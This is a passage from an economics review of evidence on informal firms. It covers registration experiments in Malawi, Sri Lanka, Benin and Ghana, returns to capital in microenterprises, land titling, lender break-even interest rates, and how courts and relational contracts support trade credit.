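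Surveys about one and two years after the start found no significant gain in sales, profits or employment. Owners who registered were much more likely to attend training and somewhat more likely to keep accounts. They also paid about $32 less in tax, because new registrants had a temporary exemption. They did not attract more customers, and their borrowing did not clearly increase.

The full package cost $1,678 for each additional firm that registered, or about 21 months of the average firm's profit. In the published version of the study, Benhassine, McKenzie and colleagues (2018) report that this cost exceeds the extra tax these firms will pay over the next decade.

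### Registration with and without a bank session in Malawi

In Sri Lanka and Benin, registering brought a firm into closer contact with the tax office. In Malawi, a firm can register its business without registering for tax. Campos, Goldstein and McKenzie used this to study the two kinds of registration separately in *How should the government bring small firms into the formal system?* A business registration certificate allows a firm to open a business bank account, apply for a bank loan or get an export license, and it creates no tax obligation. A firm that also gets a tax number must report its sales every month and, if it is small, pay 2 percent of them in tax. For the average firm in the study, this tax would have been about a tenth of profits.

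The fee for the certificate was $1.30 when the study began. But the office was in Blantyre, and an owner in the capital, Lilongwe, needed two round trips by bus, which cost about $32 in total. When interviewers asked what the certificate cost, 83 percent of owners could not say, and the others typically guessed ten times the true fee.

The sample was 3,002 unregistered firms in the two cities, and most were shops. The researchers left out businesses run from home and chose firms that had a hired worker, a fixed location with more than one person working there, or revenue above the bottom quarter. The average firm had two people, including the owner, and earned $213 a month. More than half of the owners already used a bank account, but it was almost always a personal one.

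Between June and September 2012, the researchers' team visited the firms assigned to receive help. It filled in the forms with the owners, took the photographs, paid the fees and brought back the certificates. The table shows how many owners accepted and how each offer changed average monthly sales and profits over the next three years.

| Offer | Firms | Accepted the business certificate | Change in sales | Change in profit |
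|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free business registration | 745 | 75% | +$20, not significant | +$2, not significant |
| Free business and tax registration | 293 | 69% (tax number: 4%) | +$45, not significant | +$4, not significant |
| Free business registration and bank session | 1,207 | 85% | +$131 | +$23 |
| None (control group) | 757 | no offer | average $668 | average $152 |

About 75 percent of owners were willing to register when it cost them nothing and did not lead to taxes, but only 4 percent wanted a tax number. This difference is strong evidence about why small firms stay informal. Adding tax registration to the offer also made some women wary of the certificate. In that group, only 58 percent of women accepted it, compared with 76 percent of men.

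The certificate alone changed very little. The team surveyed the firms again after about 4, 16, 28 and 35 months and lost track of at most 11 percent of them. Over that time, firms offered only free registration did not have significantly higher sales or profits than the control group. They were no more likely to take part in government tenders or use government programs, and hardly more likely to have a business bank account.

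The results were different for firms that also received an invitation to a session at NBS Bank, a private Malawian bank. Over two full days and a half-day a week later, the bank's staff and a financial trainer explained how bank accounts work and why owners should keep business money apart from household money. At the end of the second day, the bank offered participants a business account. Of the firms invited, 72 percent attended and 64 percent opened an account. Sales in this group were 20 percent higher than in the control group, and profits were 15 percent higher. (J-PAL's *Encouraging micro and small enterprises to formalize*, a 2022 review by a research network that runs randomized trials, swaps the two figures.)

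Employment did not change, so sales per worker must have risen by roughly as much as sales. A gain of that size would raise the average informal firm in the Colombian data from half the formal level of sales per worker to about 60 percent.

Helping a firm register cost about $27, only slightly more than one month's gain in profit. But the costs that Campos and colleagues list for this figure do not include the bank's twenty hours of sessions.

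### What the Malawi experiment cannot separate

No group in Malawi received an invitation to the bank session without help with registration. This makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from being registered. Let R be the effect of registration by itself, S the effect of the session by itself, and I the additional effect of having both. The firms offered only registration show that R is close to zero. The firms offered registration and the session show that

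R + S + I = 15 percent of profits.

It follows that S + I is about 15 percent, but the experiment cannot divide that sum between its two parts.

If the gain is all I, the certificate was valuable, but owners needed the session to make use of it. Unregistered firms then faced a penalty, because they could not open the account that raised profits. If the gain is all S, the penalty was zero, because owners could have learned the same lessons, used their personal accounts more carefully and earned just as much without registering. The researchers could not have offered business accounts to unregistered firms, because opening one required the certificate, but they could have invited some of those firms to the session alone.

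Campos and colleagues argue that most of the gains in sales and profits came from access to finance rather than from the teaching. Invited firms were 39 percentage points more likely than the control group to have a business account, while the certificate alone raised that share by only 1.7 points. Invited owners also said they could borrow more, and they bought more inputs. The session did not noticeably improve marketing or other business practices, as a successful business course might have. It did lead more owners to keep financial records, but holding record-keeping constant reduced the estimated gains by only about 30 percent.

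This conclusion is plausible, but the last test is weak. It removes only the part of the teaching that appears in financial records, and owners may also have learned to save more or to take less cash home. They did take business money for the household less often. Owners also chose whether to keep records, so the adjusted comparison could be biased despite the random assignment.

Firms in Benin were also offered training and help with a bank account, yet their profits did not rise. This is compatible with the result in Malawi, because far fewer firms in Benin opened an account. If Malawi's 15 percent gain came entirely from the 64 percent of firms that opened an account, those firms gained about 23 percent on average. In the two Benin groups that received the banking offer, about 6 percent of firms opened one of the special accounts. The same gain for those firms would have raised average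 profits by less than 1.5 percent, which was too small for the study to detect.

### Studies without random assignment

Some non-experimental studies have found larger benefits from registration. The best known examines SIMPLES, a Brazilian reform that simplified taxes and registration for small firms. De Mel and colleagues report that Fajnzylber, Maloney and Montes-Rojas found that firms that opened just after the reform were larger and more likely to have a permanent location than those that opened before it, and concluded that being formal had improved their performance.

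De Mel and colleagues object that the reform may have changed who opened a business. If simpler taxes lead a salaried mechanic with savings to start a workshop, the average new firm becomes larger even though no existing firm has improved. Lower taxes can also help a firm directly. As in Ulyssea's simulations, comparing firms before and after a tax reform cannot separate that benefit from the benefit of registering.

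Studies also disagree about how much SIMPLES increased registration. Monteiro and Assunção found that new retail firms were more likely to be formal after the reform than new firms in sectors it did not cover. Caio Piza reexamined the reform in 2018, and J-PAL lists his study among those that found no increase in registration from simpler procedures in Brazil. If the reform did not lead firms to register, differences between firms opened before and after it do not measure the effect of registration.

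In Bolivia, registering takes more time and money for firms far from the registration office. McKenzie and Sakho therefore treated differences in registration between near and distant firms as if they came from a random offer to register, which is valid only if distance does not affect profits in some other way. They found that some firms facing high registration costs would gain from registering for tax and others would lose. The gains came mainly from being able to issue receipts, which helped firms reach more customers. Similarly, registered firms in Sri Lanka used more receipts, and a few of them profited greatly.

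Comparing firms before and after they register can be misleading. McCaig and Pavcnik, cited by Campos and colleagues, found that Vietnam's informal sector shrank where and when the economy grew faster. If firms register because business is good, their sales will be higher in the years after registration even if registration has no effect. This may partly explain why the Colombian firms sold a fifth more per worker in their formal years. Registration could also have caused the increase, since the experiments don't rule out an effect of that size.

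### How large a gain the experiments could have missed

A statistically insignificant estimate may mean that registration has no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. J-PAL reviewed seven randomized trials and four other studies, and warns that most of them lack the statistical power to measure effects on performance, because so few firms registered.

Low take-up makes the effect of registration much harder to detect. If registering raises a firm's profit by $10, an offer that leads half the firms to register raises average profit by $5, while one that leads a tenth to register raises it by only $1. Detecting a difference one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many firms, because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size.

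The range of effects consistent with each experiment is therefore more informative than the word "insignificant". The figures below give the effect on firms that registered because of the experiment, as a share of the control group's average profit. The ranges for Sri Lanka and Malawi are approximate and were calculated from the published estimates.

| Experiment | Estimated effect of registering on profit | 95% range |
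|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka, capital held constant | +29% | −22% to +81% |
| Benin | −19% | −67% to +30% |
| Malawi, certificate only | +2% | −16% to +21% |

The results from Sri Lanka and Benin are compatible with anything from a serious loss to a substantial gain. The Malawi result is much more precise because so many owners accepted the certificate, but it is still compatible with gains of up to about 20 percent in profits and about 30 percent in sales.

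Even a gain at the top of that range is small next to the productivity gap. An informal firm half as productive as formal firms would have to double its output per worker to catch up, and one a fifth as productive would have to increase it fivefold. In Malawi the number of employees hardly changed, so sales per worker cannot have risen by much more than sales did. For firms like these, lacking a certificate therefore explains at most a modest part of the gap.

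The certificate is only one part of being formal, however. Malawi's newly registered firms still paid no tax on their sales and mostly had no business account. The experiment measured what they gained from the certificate, which may be much less than a firm would gain if it could also borrow, enforce contracts and grow without fear of inspectors.

### Whether the gains come later

A new certificate may take years to raise profits, especially if the owner first has to build a record with a bank. The Malawi data partly support this. In the group invited to the bank, the gain in profits was smaller after 4 months than in the later surveys, where it was stable, so a study that stopped after the first survey would have underestimated it. But firms with only the certificate showed no gain after 35 months, the longest follow-up in any of these experiments.

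A serious weakness of a recent trial in Ghana is that it followed firms for only a short time. In *Formalizing the informal sector in Ghana*, Asuming, Dzansi and Telli (2025) studied 2,943 unregistered firms in and around Accra, the capital. They assigned 632 firms to receive help with the forms and delivery of the certificate, 630 to a waiver of the fee of about $8, and 633 to a visit explaining the benefits of registration. The other 1,048 were the control group. Help with the process raised registration by 7.2 percentage points, while the waiver and the explanation had no significant effect. In interviews, owners who had declined most often said they feared being taxed, since registration in Ghana includes a tax number.

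Asuming and colleagues found no effect on profits, but the trial could hardly have detected one. Firms could accept the offers until February 2025, and the final survey took place in March and April, so some had been registered for only weeks. The researchers interviewed 69 percent of the sample. Firms offered help were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have added to their assets, and firms offered the fee waiver were 5.4 percentage points more likely to report ever having taken a loan. The loan result is difficult to attribute to registration, because the waiver did not significantly increase registration rates.

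Other recent trials will not settle how registration affects sales and profits. *Nudging Microentrepreneurs into Formalization in Brazil* (Lenz and Valdivia, 2026) tracks the registration of 728 entrepreneurs and whether their businesses survive, but not what they earn. An experiment listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials in advance, tests whether information leads people to join a simplified regime called RESIMPLE. It is due to end in September 2026, and its main outcomes are the intention to register and registration itself. *Formalizing employment in Africa's small firms* (Fietz, Lakemann and colleagues, 2026) covers 448 firms in Côte d'Ivoire, but its program encouraged owners to give workers written contracts and pay the minimum wage, which concerns the intensive margin of informality rather than whether a firm registers.

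Firms that go back to being informal also complicate longer follow-ups. In Colombia, free registration and personal visits raised the share of firms operating formally by 5.5 percentage points, but J-PAL reports that the effect had disappeared a year later. The owners who had formalized apparently did not find it worth continuing.

### Firms that might gain more

The experiments may also have studied the wrong firms, because they sampled only unregistered businesses and many of the owners with the most to gain had already registered. In the Sri Lankan sample, owners who expected to reach fifteen or more workers were less likely to accept payment for registering, probably because stricter labor rules apply at that size. The experiment therefore measured the effect mainly on firms whose owners expected to stay smaller. De Mel and colleagues add that simpler registration might encourage capable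 people to start businesses, an effect that experiments on existing informal firms cannot measure.

There is only weak evidence that larger or more capable firms gain more from registering. Some of it comes from the few firms in Sri Lanka that grew fast. In Benin, the estimated effects on performance were better for educated owners and for firms that already resembled formal ones, but these differences were no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. J-PAL notes that where studies find gains, relatively large informal firms account for most of them.

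This objection is a good reason not to use these experiments to predict what would happen to a hundred-person factory that lost its registration. It casts less doubt on what they show about the productivity gap, because the average informal firm in the World Bank surveys has four workers, which is much closer to the size of the firms in the experiments.

Some benefits of registration might appear only if many firms registered together. A registered company can usually reclaim the value-added tax it pays to registered suppliers but has nothing to reclaim when it buys from unregistered ones, which gives it a reason to avoid them. J-PAL cites evidence from India that supply chains divide between firms that pay the tax and firms that do not. A furniture workshop that registers gains little from being able to issue tax receipts if all its customers are informal, but the receipts might win it orders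 if its customers registered too.

An experiment that compares individual firms cannot measure this kind of gain. It can also overstate the benefit to the whole economy, because a registered shop can grow by taking customers from the unregistered shop next door, whose sales then fall. Some of the 20 percent increase in sales in Malawi may have come from customers who switched shops in this way.

To measure these effects, researchers would have to persuade most firms in some markets to register and compare those markets with others. The tax-letter experiment in Dhaka assigned whole markets at random, and firms that received no letter were no more likely to register when their neighbors had received one. But so few firms registered in any market that the experiment could not show what happens to sales when most of a firm's customers and competitors are formal.

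## Credit and capital

Most firms in the registration experiments received a certificate but no loan, so the experiments provide little evidence of how much a firm would produce if registration also brought it credit. A shortage of capital is part of the penalty for being informal only if lenders would lend more, or on better terms, to the same owner after registration.

### What a lender gains from a registered borrower

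A registered business can offer a lender a confirmed identity, financial records, collateral and an enforceable claim. Official confirmation of identity makes it harder for an owner to default at one bank and then borrow from another. Accounts and tax returns help the lender judge whether the business can repay. If the business defaults, the lender may take and sell the collateral. The lender can also ask a court to order payment, though the value of this claim depends on how quickly courts recover debts.

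A registration certificate supplies only part of this. It identifies the business, but the owner still has to keep accounts and have collateral. The owner of an informal firm may have an identity card and the deed to a house, and can use them to borrow personally.

These advantages affect the interest rate at which a lender breaks even. Let f be the cost of the lender's funds, p the share of borrowers who default, R the share of the principal that the lender recovers from them, and r the interest rate. The lender breaks even when

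(1 − p)(1 + r) + p·R = 1 + f.

Suppose a bank lends $100 to each of 100 owners for a year, its funds cost 10 percent, and 20 of the owners default. The bank needs $11,000 back. If it recovers nothing from the defaulters, the other 80 must pay $137.50 each, so the interest rate is 37.5 percent. If it recovers $70 from each defaulter, it needs only $9,600 from the other 80, or $120 each, and can charge 20 percent.

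| Share of borrowers who default | Principal recovered from defaulters | Break-even interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 37.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 32.5% |
| 20% | 70% | 20% |
| 10% | none | 22.2% |
| 10% | 70% | 14.4% |

Good records can lower a bank's break-even interest rate nearly as much as good collateral can. If records help the bank turn away enough risky borrowers to halve the default rate, the break-even interest rate falls from 37.5 to 22.2 percent, even though the bank still recovers nothing from defaulters.

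Loan size also affects the interest rate, whatever the borrower's legal status. If a loan costs $10 to process, a bank that lends $100 and recovers nothing from defaulters has to charge 50 percent. On a $5,000 loan, the same $10 adds almost nothing to the rate.

A bank may also refuse to lend at any interest rate. At 37.5 percent, careful owners with modest plans may stop applying, which leaves the bank with riskier borrowers. If the default rate then rises to 30 percent, the bank must charge 57 percent to break even, and that rate may drive away even more of the careful owners.

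### Returns to capital in very small firms

If small firms are short of capital, an owner who receives more should earn a return on it well above the market interest rate. De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2008) tested this in *Returns to Capital in Microenterprises* by giving cash or equipment to randomly chosen Sri Lankan firms. Their main sample was 408 businesses, such as small groceries, tailors and bicycle repairers. None had paid employees or more than 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) of capital apart from land and buildings. Less than a quarter had registered.

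The researchers presented the grants as prizes for taking part in a survey. Winners received 10,000 or 20,000 rupees, either in cash or as equipment and stock of their choice. The smaller grant was worth about three months of the median firm's profit. The researchers then surveyed the firms every quarter until April 2007.

A grant of 10,000 rupees raised monthly profit by 541 rupees on average. Some owners worked longer hours after the grant. After subtracting the value of that time, de Mel and colleagues estimated a return of 4.6 to 5.3 percent a month, or 55 to 63 percent a year. Banks and microfinance lenders charged 12 to 20 percent a year after inflation. The gain was about as large in the second year as in the first. The title of a later paper from the project, listed in J-PAL's *Offering Cash and In-Kind Transfers to Grow and Sustain Microenterprises*, describes the effects as long-lasting.

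The 5.3 percent estimate is imprecise. Its 95 percent range runs from just under 1 percent to almost 10 percent a month, and the bottom of that range is below the banks' rates. But other studies that de Mel and colleagues cite also found high returns, including 74 to 100 percent a year among Indian firms that gained access to bank credit.

De Mel and colleagues found that the grants raised profits more in poorer households and among owners with more schooling. A shortage of credit would produce this result, since poor households have less of their own money to invest and able owners can use more capital. Owners might also pass up such returns because they fear losing borrowed money, but then the grants should have raised profits most for cautious owners and for those with uncertain sales. The researchers measured caution with a lottery played for real money and found neither pattern.

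Returns varied widely around the average. Businesses owned by women, about half the sample, showed no gain. The researchers used each owner's characteristics to predict that about 60 percent of women and just over 20 percent of men would earn returns below the market interest rate. By that estimate, about four in ten owners would lose money by borrowing. De Mel and colleagues suggest that this variation may explain why lenders hesitate, since a bank that cannot identify the owners with high returns risks lending to many who cannot repay.

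The interest rate would matter even to the average owner. Monthly payments on a two-year loan of 10,000 rupees would be about 509 rupees at 20 percent interest and 598 at 37.5 percent. An extra monthly profit of 541 rupees covers the first payment but not the second, so better recovery from defaulters, by lowering interest rates, could determine whether a loan pays for itself within its term.

A high return on a small investment adds little to the size of a business. The 541-rupee gain was about 14 percent of average monthly profit, and the grants did not lead to more work by family members or hired workers. Doubling the average profit at the same rate of return would take about 71,000 rupees, nearly four times the median firm's capital, and the return would probably fall long before investment reached that level. Some of the gain also came at other firms' expense. In the bamboo trade, where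 the government restricts harvesting, owners with grants apparently bought up the available bamboo and left less for their neighbors.

Microcredit should help a business less than a grant, because the owner must repay it with interest. La Porta and Shleifer, citing a randomized trial by Karlan and Zinman, conclude that small loans help informal owners a little but almost never lead to significant growth or make their businesses formal.

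It is also unclear why firms with such high returns stay small. An owner who reinvested a return of 5 percent every month would double the invested sum in about fourteen months without borrowing. Yet the median firm in the experiment was five years old and had only about $180 of equipment and stock. Family expenses may use up the profits, or returns may fall quickly as the business grows. In either case, lack of credit cannot fully explain why these firms are small.

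### Land titles as collateral

De Soto's best-known argument about credit, made in *The Mystery of Capital* (2000), is that poor people already own substantial wealth in houses and workshops, but without legal title it is "dead capital" because no bank will accept it as security. He argued that with a title, an owner could borrow, buy machines and produce more. *Effects of land titling on the urban poor* (2015), a replication of research in Buenos Aires, lists two further reasons to expect benefits from titling: secure owners have more incentive to invest, and clear ownership makes land easier to sell.

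Comparing people with and without land titles runs into the selection problem, since richer and better-organized families are more likely to get one. *Property Rights for the Poor* (Galiani and Schargrodsky 2010) studies a case in which chance largely determined who got a title. In 1981, about 1,800 families occupied wasteland on the outskirts of Buenos Aires and divided it into plots. They believed the land belonged to the state, but it had thirteen sets of private owners. A 1984 law expropriated the land to give it to the families. Eight of the thirteen accepted the government's compensation, and five went to court for more.

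Families on the surrendered land received titles in 1989, while their neighbors on the disputed land had to wait. One lawsuit ended in 1998, and the families on that land then received titles. The other four were still pending when Galiani and Schargrodsky wrote their paper. The plots were almost identical, and the families could not have known in 1981 which owners would sue. The two groups also had similar schooling and family backgrounds when they arrived.

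In surveys from 2003 and 2007, houses with titles had 12 percent more floor space and scored 37 percent higher on an index of quality than those without. Households with titles were smaller, and their children stayed in school longer. But titles had only modest effects on access to credit, and household heads with titles did no better in the labor market than those without.

The weak effect on credit may be partly due to the restrictions on the titles. Families could not transfer the land for ten years, which made it poor collateral. But for those who received titles in 1989, the ban had ended four years before the first survey. The land's value was another limitation, since a comparable plot was worth about seven months' income for a household in the poorest fifth of the city. A lender would also have had to rely on courts that left compensation claims unresolved for more than twenty years.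 If delays and legal fees cut a bank's recovery from 70 to 20 percent of the principal, the break-even rate in the earlier example would be 32.5 percent, not much lower than with no collateral.

The study covers family homes, so it cannot establish what a property title would do for a workshop. Galiani and Schargrodsky write that earlier research found the same combination of more investment and little new credit. They cite Field's work on investment and on labor supply, and Field and Torero's study of credit and land titling in Peru.

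These results count against de Soto's claim that titles unlock loans but support his view that insecure property discourages investment. The families in Buenos Aires improved their houses largely without bank loans. But registering a firm does not give its owner secure land.

### Whether credit or management is the obstacle

Informal owners have little doubt that they need credit. Finance was the obstacle they named most often in the World Bank surveys, and 93 percent of the owners in the Sri Lankan grant experiment said that lack of finance was holding back their growth. La Porta and Shleifer report that in surveys of ten countries, mostly in Africa, three quarters of informal owners expected registration to give them better access to finance, while only 14 percent expected better access to markets.

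Finance is also the most common complaint among registered firms. It was the main obstacle for 20.6 percent of small registered firms and 13.6 percent of big ones, both less than half the share among informal firms. La Porta and Shleifer reply that registration may not explain the difference. Banks may lend only to skilled owners, or may require accounting books that informal owners seldom keep. Poor management would then explain both why a business cannot borrow and why it produces little.

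The registration experiments partly support this reply. Newly registered firms in Sri Lanka and Benin did not clearly borrow more, and in Malawi the certificate raised profits only when the owner was also invited to a bank session. Owners who expected a certificate to get them a loan were apparently too optimistic.

The grant experiment counts against the stronger claim that capital would be wasted on these owners. If poor management were the only problem, more equipment and stock should have added little to profit, but on average they added a good deal. The differences between owners offer both sides some support, though. Each additional year of schooling raised the monthly gain from a 10,000-rupee grant by 156 rupees. De Mel and colleagues take this as evidence that able owners are the most short of capital. It also means capital produces much less for owners with little schooling, which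 is close to what La Porta and Shleifer argue.

Brazilian data confirm that informal firms borrow less, but don't establish why. In *Public Financing with Financial Frictions and Underground Economy*, Erosa, Fuster and Martinez use the 2003 survey of small businesses to compare formal and informal firms in the same industry with the same number of workers and value added per worker. The informal firms had about 42 percent less debt and 48 percent less capital. (The paper gives 54 and 66 percent, but these are differences in logarithms.) Among owners who sought credit, 73.6 percent of those with formal firms used a bank, compared with 53 percent of those with informal firms. Erosa and colleagues caution that owners who choose to stay informal may want less capital.

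Ali and Marouani (2020), in *Household Enterprises*, claim to have isolated the effect of registration on 3,765 family businesses in Egypt. Like McKenzie and Sakho in Bolivia, they used distance to the tax office as the source of differences in registration. They found that registration raised profit somewhat and value added per worker much more, mainly because registered firms had more capital.

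This result has two problems. Businesses far from a tax office may also be far from customers and banks, so distance could affect output in ways other than through registration. Ali and Marouani also calculate value added in a questionable way. They add a firm's earnings, its wages and a capital cost estimated from the size of its capital stock, so a firm with more equipment appears more productive even if the equipment adds nothing to its earnings. That alone could make the effect on productivity look larger than the effect on profit and make capital look like the cause.

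### Credit limits and informality in one model

Erosa and colleagues extend Ulyssea's model of Brazil by adding capital and letting people choose between taking a job and running their own business. Owners can use capital only up to a fixed multiple of their own assets, 1.84 for formal owners and 1.45 for informal ones. Someone with 1,000 reais can therefore run a formal business with up to 1,840 reais of capital or an informal one with up to 1,450. Erosa and colleagues then change one feature of the model economy at a time.

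| Change in the model | Total output | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no credit limits | +27.4% | +15.1% |
| Costs of running an informal firm raised fivefold | +10.8% | +6.6% |
| The same increase in costs, in an economy with almost no credit limits | +4.3% | +2.8% |
| Free registration | +0.4% | +0.2% |

In this model, credit limits do far more damage than the cost of registering. They also account for much of the harm from informality, since pushing firms into the formal sector raises output less than half as much when owners can borrow freely as when they can't. This is partly because credit limits keep some productive owners' firms too small for registration to be worthwhile.

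Much of the 27.4 percent gain comes from changes in who runs a business, as the selection argument would suggest, so the figure does not measure what existing informal firms would gain from a loan. When capital is plentiful, large firms hire more people and wages rise by 11 to 13 percent, so many of the self-employed give up their businesses and take jobs. The self-employed share of the labor force falls from about 25 to 13 percent. In a version of the model that prevents people from changing occupation, output rises by only 10.8 percent. The scenario is also extreme, because it lets owners use up to a hundred times their own assets.

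The credit advantage of registering is much smaller. Moving from the informal to the formal borrowing limit gives an owner 27 percent more capital, which raises output by about 7 percent under the model's production function if the number of workers stays the same. Even this may be too high, because Erosa and colleagues chose the two limits to reproduce how much formal and informal firms borrow. If informal firms borrow less partly because they want less credit, the actual limits differ by less than those in the model.

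A shortage of capital from all causes could explain considerably more of the gap. Suppose that output per worker rises with capital per worker to the power of 0.3, a conventional assumption. If informal firms earn 60 percent a year on additional capital, as in Sri Lanka, and formal firms earn only the market rate of about 15 percent, informal firms would have about a seventh as much capital per worker. Their output per worker would then be 55 percent of the formal level, close to the ratio among very small firms in Colombia. Allowing for wear on equipment would make the shortfall smaller.

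The same assumption rules out capital as the main explanation for the 20 percent average in the World Bank surveys. With the same technology and skill as formal firms, informal firms would produce a fifth as much per worker only if they had about half a percent as much capital per worker. Their return on additional capital would then be more than forty times as high, far above anything researchers have measured.

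## Contracts, courts and private ways of enforcing promises

A sawmill that delivers timber today and collects the money next month is lending to its customer. Much of the trade between firms works this way, because one side has to deliver or pay before the other. A seller who cannot make customers pay will deal mainly in cash or with people they already know, and may turn down orders that would let the business grow. If registered firms can rely on courts and informal firms cannot, this lost business is part of the penalty for being informal. How much business they lose depends on how well firms can enforce promises themselves and how much courts add.

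### When a buyer pays without a court

Suppose a buyer has received goods and gains g by not paying for them. The seller then refuses all further trade, which would have been worth v to the buyer in every later period. The buyer values a dollar in the next period at δ dollars today, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 for a patient buyer who expects to stay in business. The lost trade is worth

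δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

to the buyer today. The buyer pays if this is at least as large as g, which means that

δ ≥ g/(g + v).

In a relational contract, both sides keep their promises because they value future dealings, not because a court would enforce them.

If g is 100 and v is 10, the buyer pays only if δ is at least 0.91. With monthly periods, a buyer who can borrow at 5 percent a month has a δ of about 0.95 and pays. But if the buyer also has a 5 percent chance each month of closing or moving away, δ falls to about 0.90 and the buyer keeps the money.

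Now suppose a court would recover 60 of the 100. Refusing to pay then gains the buyer only 40, so δ need only be 40/50, or 0.80, and the seller can trust buyers who are less patient or less likely to stay. The seller can also trust buyers who plan to buy less, because at a δ of 0.85 the future trade has to be worth only 7.1 a period with the court, compared with 17.6 without it. Courts therefore let a firm deal with more strangers. This court isn't enough by itself, though, because a buyer who will never return still gains 40 by not paying.

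Here, v is what the buyer loses by having to switch to the next best supplier. If another sawmill offers the same timber on the same terms, a buyer cut off by the first loses almost nothing. Competition among suppliers therefore makes buyers' promises less reliable, even though it usually benefits buyers.

### Trade credit with and without courts

Manufacturers in Vietnam in the 1990s gave customers credit while relying on relational contracts alone. McMillan and Woodruff (1999) surveyed 259 manufacturers outside the state sector in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City for *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam*. Of the managers asked, 91 percent said courts could not enforce a contract with a customer. Yet private customers paid an average of 38 percent of their bills after delivery, and in about a fifth of these relationships they paid the whole bill after delivery.

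Sellers gave credit mostly where the repeated-dealing condition predicts. The share of the bill that customers paid after delivery was 13 percentage points lower if the seller's main competitor was in the same neighborhood, so that the customer could easily switch. The share was 14 points higher after two years of trading than at the start, and 20 points higher for customers whom the seller had found through other manufacturers.

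Other manufacturers may have helped by vouching for a customer or by joining in punishing one who defaulted. To distinguish between these explanations, McMillan and Woodruff looked at older relationships. Once a seller has dealt with a customer for a year or two, an old recommendation adds little information, so its effect should fade. The effect did not fade, which suggests that customers paid partly because other suppliers would hear if they didn't.

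The firms belonged to the national chamber of commerce, so they were probably more successful than average. They were not informal in the sense used here, but they had to trade as if courts did not exist, and the median firm still had 32 workers. If firms can reach that size without usable courts, a lack of courts is unlikely to be the main reason that the average informal firm in the World Bank surveys has only four workers.

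Johnson, McMillan and Woodruff (2002) asked similar questions of 1,471 private manufacturers in Poland, Slovakia, Romania, Russia and Ukraine in *Courts and Relational Contracts*. Courts there were weak but not useless, and 68 percent of managers said a firm could use them to enforce a contract. These managers let customers pay about 5 percentage points more of the bill after delivery than other managers did. The difference was 17 points in relationships of two months or less. In relationships older than a year, it was 4.5 points and not statistically significant.

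| Feature of the relationship | Vietnam | Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Longer dealings | +14 points after two years | +12 points after two months |
| Seller found the customer through other firms | +20 | +15 |
| Seller found the customer through family (Eastern Europe: family or friends) | not significant | +15 |
| Seller's trade association offers information or arbitration | not significant | +4 |
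| Seller believes courts can enforce contracts | not estimated | +5 (+17 in the first two months) |

The figures are differences in the share of the bill that customers paid after delivery. They suggest that a usable court increases trust in a new customer about as much as the first few months of doing business together. After that, the relationship itself gives the customer a reason to pay, and the court adds little.

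The study's weakness is that it measures beliefs about courts, and a trusting manager may think well of both courts and customers. If managers who believed in the courts were especially trustworthy, their own suppliers should have given them more credit. Johnson and colleagues checked and found that the suppliers did not. But a manager can be trusting without being especially trustworthy, so this check only partly resolves the problem. When the researchers analyzed each country separately (with Russia and Ukraine combined), the effect of courts was statistically significant only in Slovakia.

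### Guilds, private judges and credit bureaus

A buyer who cheats one supplier has more to lose if other suppliers hear about it. Suppose five suppliers are each worth 10 a period to the buyer, and all five stop selling to anyone who leaves a bill of 100 unpaid. The required δ falls from 0.91 to 100/150, or 0.67, which is below the 0.80 needed with the court in the earlier example. A well-informed group of traders can therefore enforce promises better than a mediocre court.

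The economic historian Avner Greif found such a group in the records of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They hired one another as agents in distant ports, where an agent could easily steal the goods. According to Greif, members of the group refused to employ any agent who had cheated one of them. The boycott worked because members wrote to each other constantly and knew who belonged.

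In a larger group, nobody can know everyone else's history. Milgrom, North and Weingast explained how the law merchant, the private commercial law of medieval Europe, could solve this problem. In their model, a trader pays a private judge to find out whether a prospective partner has an unpaid judgment. If the partner has none but then cheats, the trader can ask the judge for damages. The judge has no police and cannot seize anything, but he keeps a record of cheats who do not pay the damages, and the next trader who checks will refuse to deal with them. This works only if the judge is honest, since a corrupt one could hide a judgment for a bribe or threaten to invent one.

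Merchant guilds protected their members against rulers, who could seize a foreign trader's goods. A ruler lost little if one merchant stayed away in protest. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued that a guild could threaten a serious loss by ordering all its members to leave. The guild also had to stop members from breaking the boycott, because goods became scarce and the high prices tempted merchants to keep trading.

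Trade associations and credit bureaus do similar work today. In Eastern Europe, 37 percent of the firms belonged to an association that offered information about trading partners or arbitrated disputes. Membership had a small effect on credit, which disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Only 9 percent of the Vietnamese manufacturers belonged to such an association, and membership made no measurable difference. Credit bureaus hardly existed, and 1 percent of the Eastern European firms had used one to check a customer. Among Russian firms that reported a dispute, 48 percent had used what the survey called an informal private agency specializing in such cases. Johnson and colleagues found no sign that access to these private enforcers led firms to give more credit.

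All these arrangements depend on knowing who cheated. A buyer who can return under another name escapes the record and loses nothing, whether that buyer is a traveling merchant or an anonymous AI agent. An informal firm has no registered name for a bureau to list, although its owner can build a personal reputation.

The economist Avinash Dixit argues that gossip becomes less effective at enforcing promises as a community grows. In a small community, news of cheating reaches nearly everyone the cheat might deal with next. In a larger one, it reaches a smaller share of possible partners, and the cheat can replace a lost supplier more easily. Courts are expensive to set up and run, so they are worthwhile only when there is a lot of trade to protect. A middle-sized economy can therefore be worse off than either a village or a large country, because gossip no longer works well and there is not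 yet enough trade to justify good courts. Many informal firms sell to neighbors, where gossip still works well. They would need courts more if they tried to sell across the city.

### New suppliers and custom-made parts

Even reliable private arrangements have the drawback of tying firms to their existing partners. Johnson and colleagues asked managers what they would do if an unfamiliar firm offered an input for 10 percent less than their current supplier. Managers said they would switch completely in half of the cases, buy from both suppliers in about a third, and refuse the offer in 15.5 percent. Those who believed in the courts were significantly more willing to try the new supplier. This was also true for custom-made inputs, which are riskier because a buyer cannot quickly replace a bad delivery.

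The saving from a cheaper supplier is modest. The unregistered firms in La Porta and Shleifer's 2008 data spent about 30 percent of sales on raw materials, so a 10 percent discount on all raw materials would save about 3 percent of sales. If nothing else changed, value added per worker would rise by 4 or 5 percent. The gain could be larger if the new supplier made something the firm could not get before.

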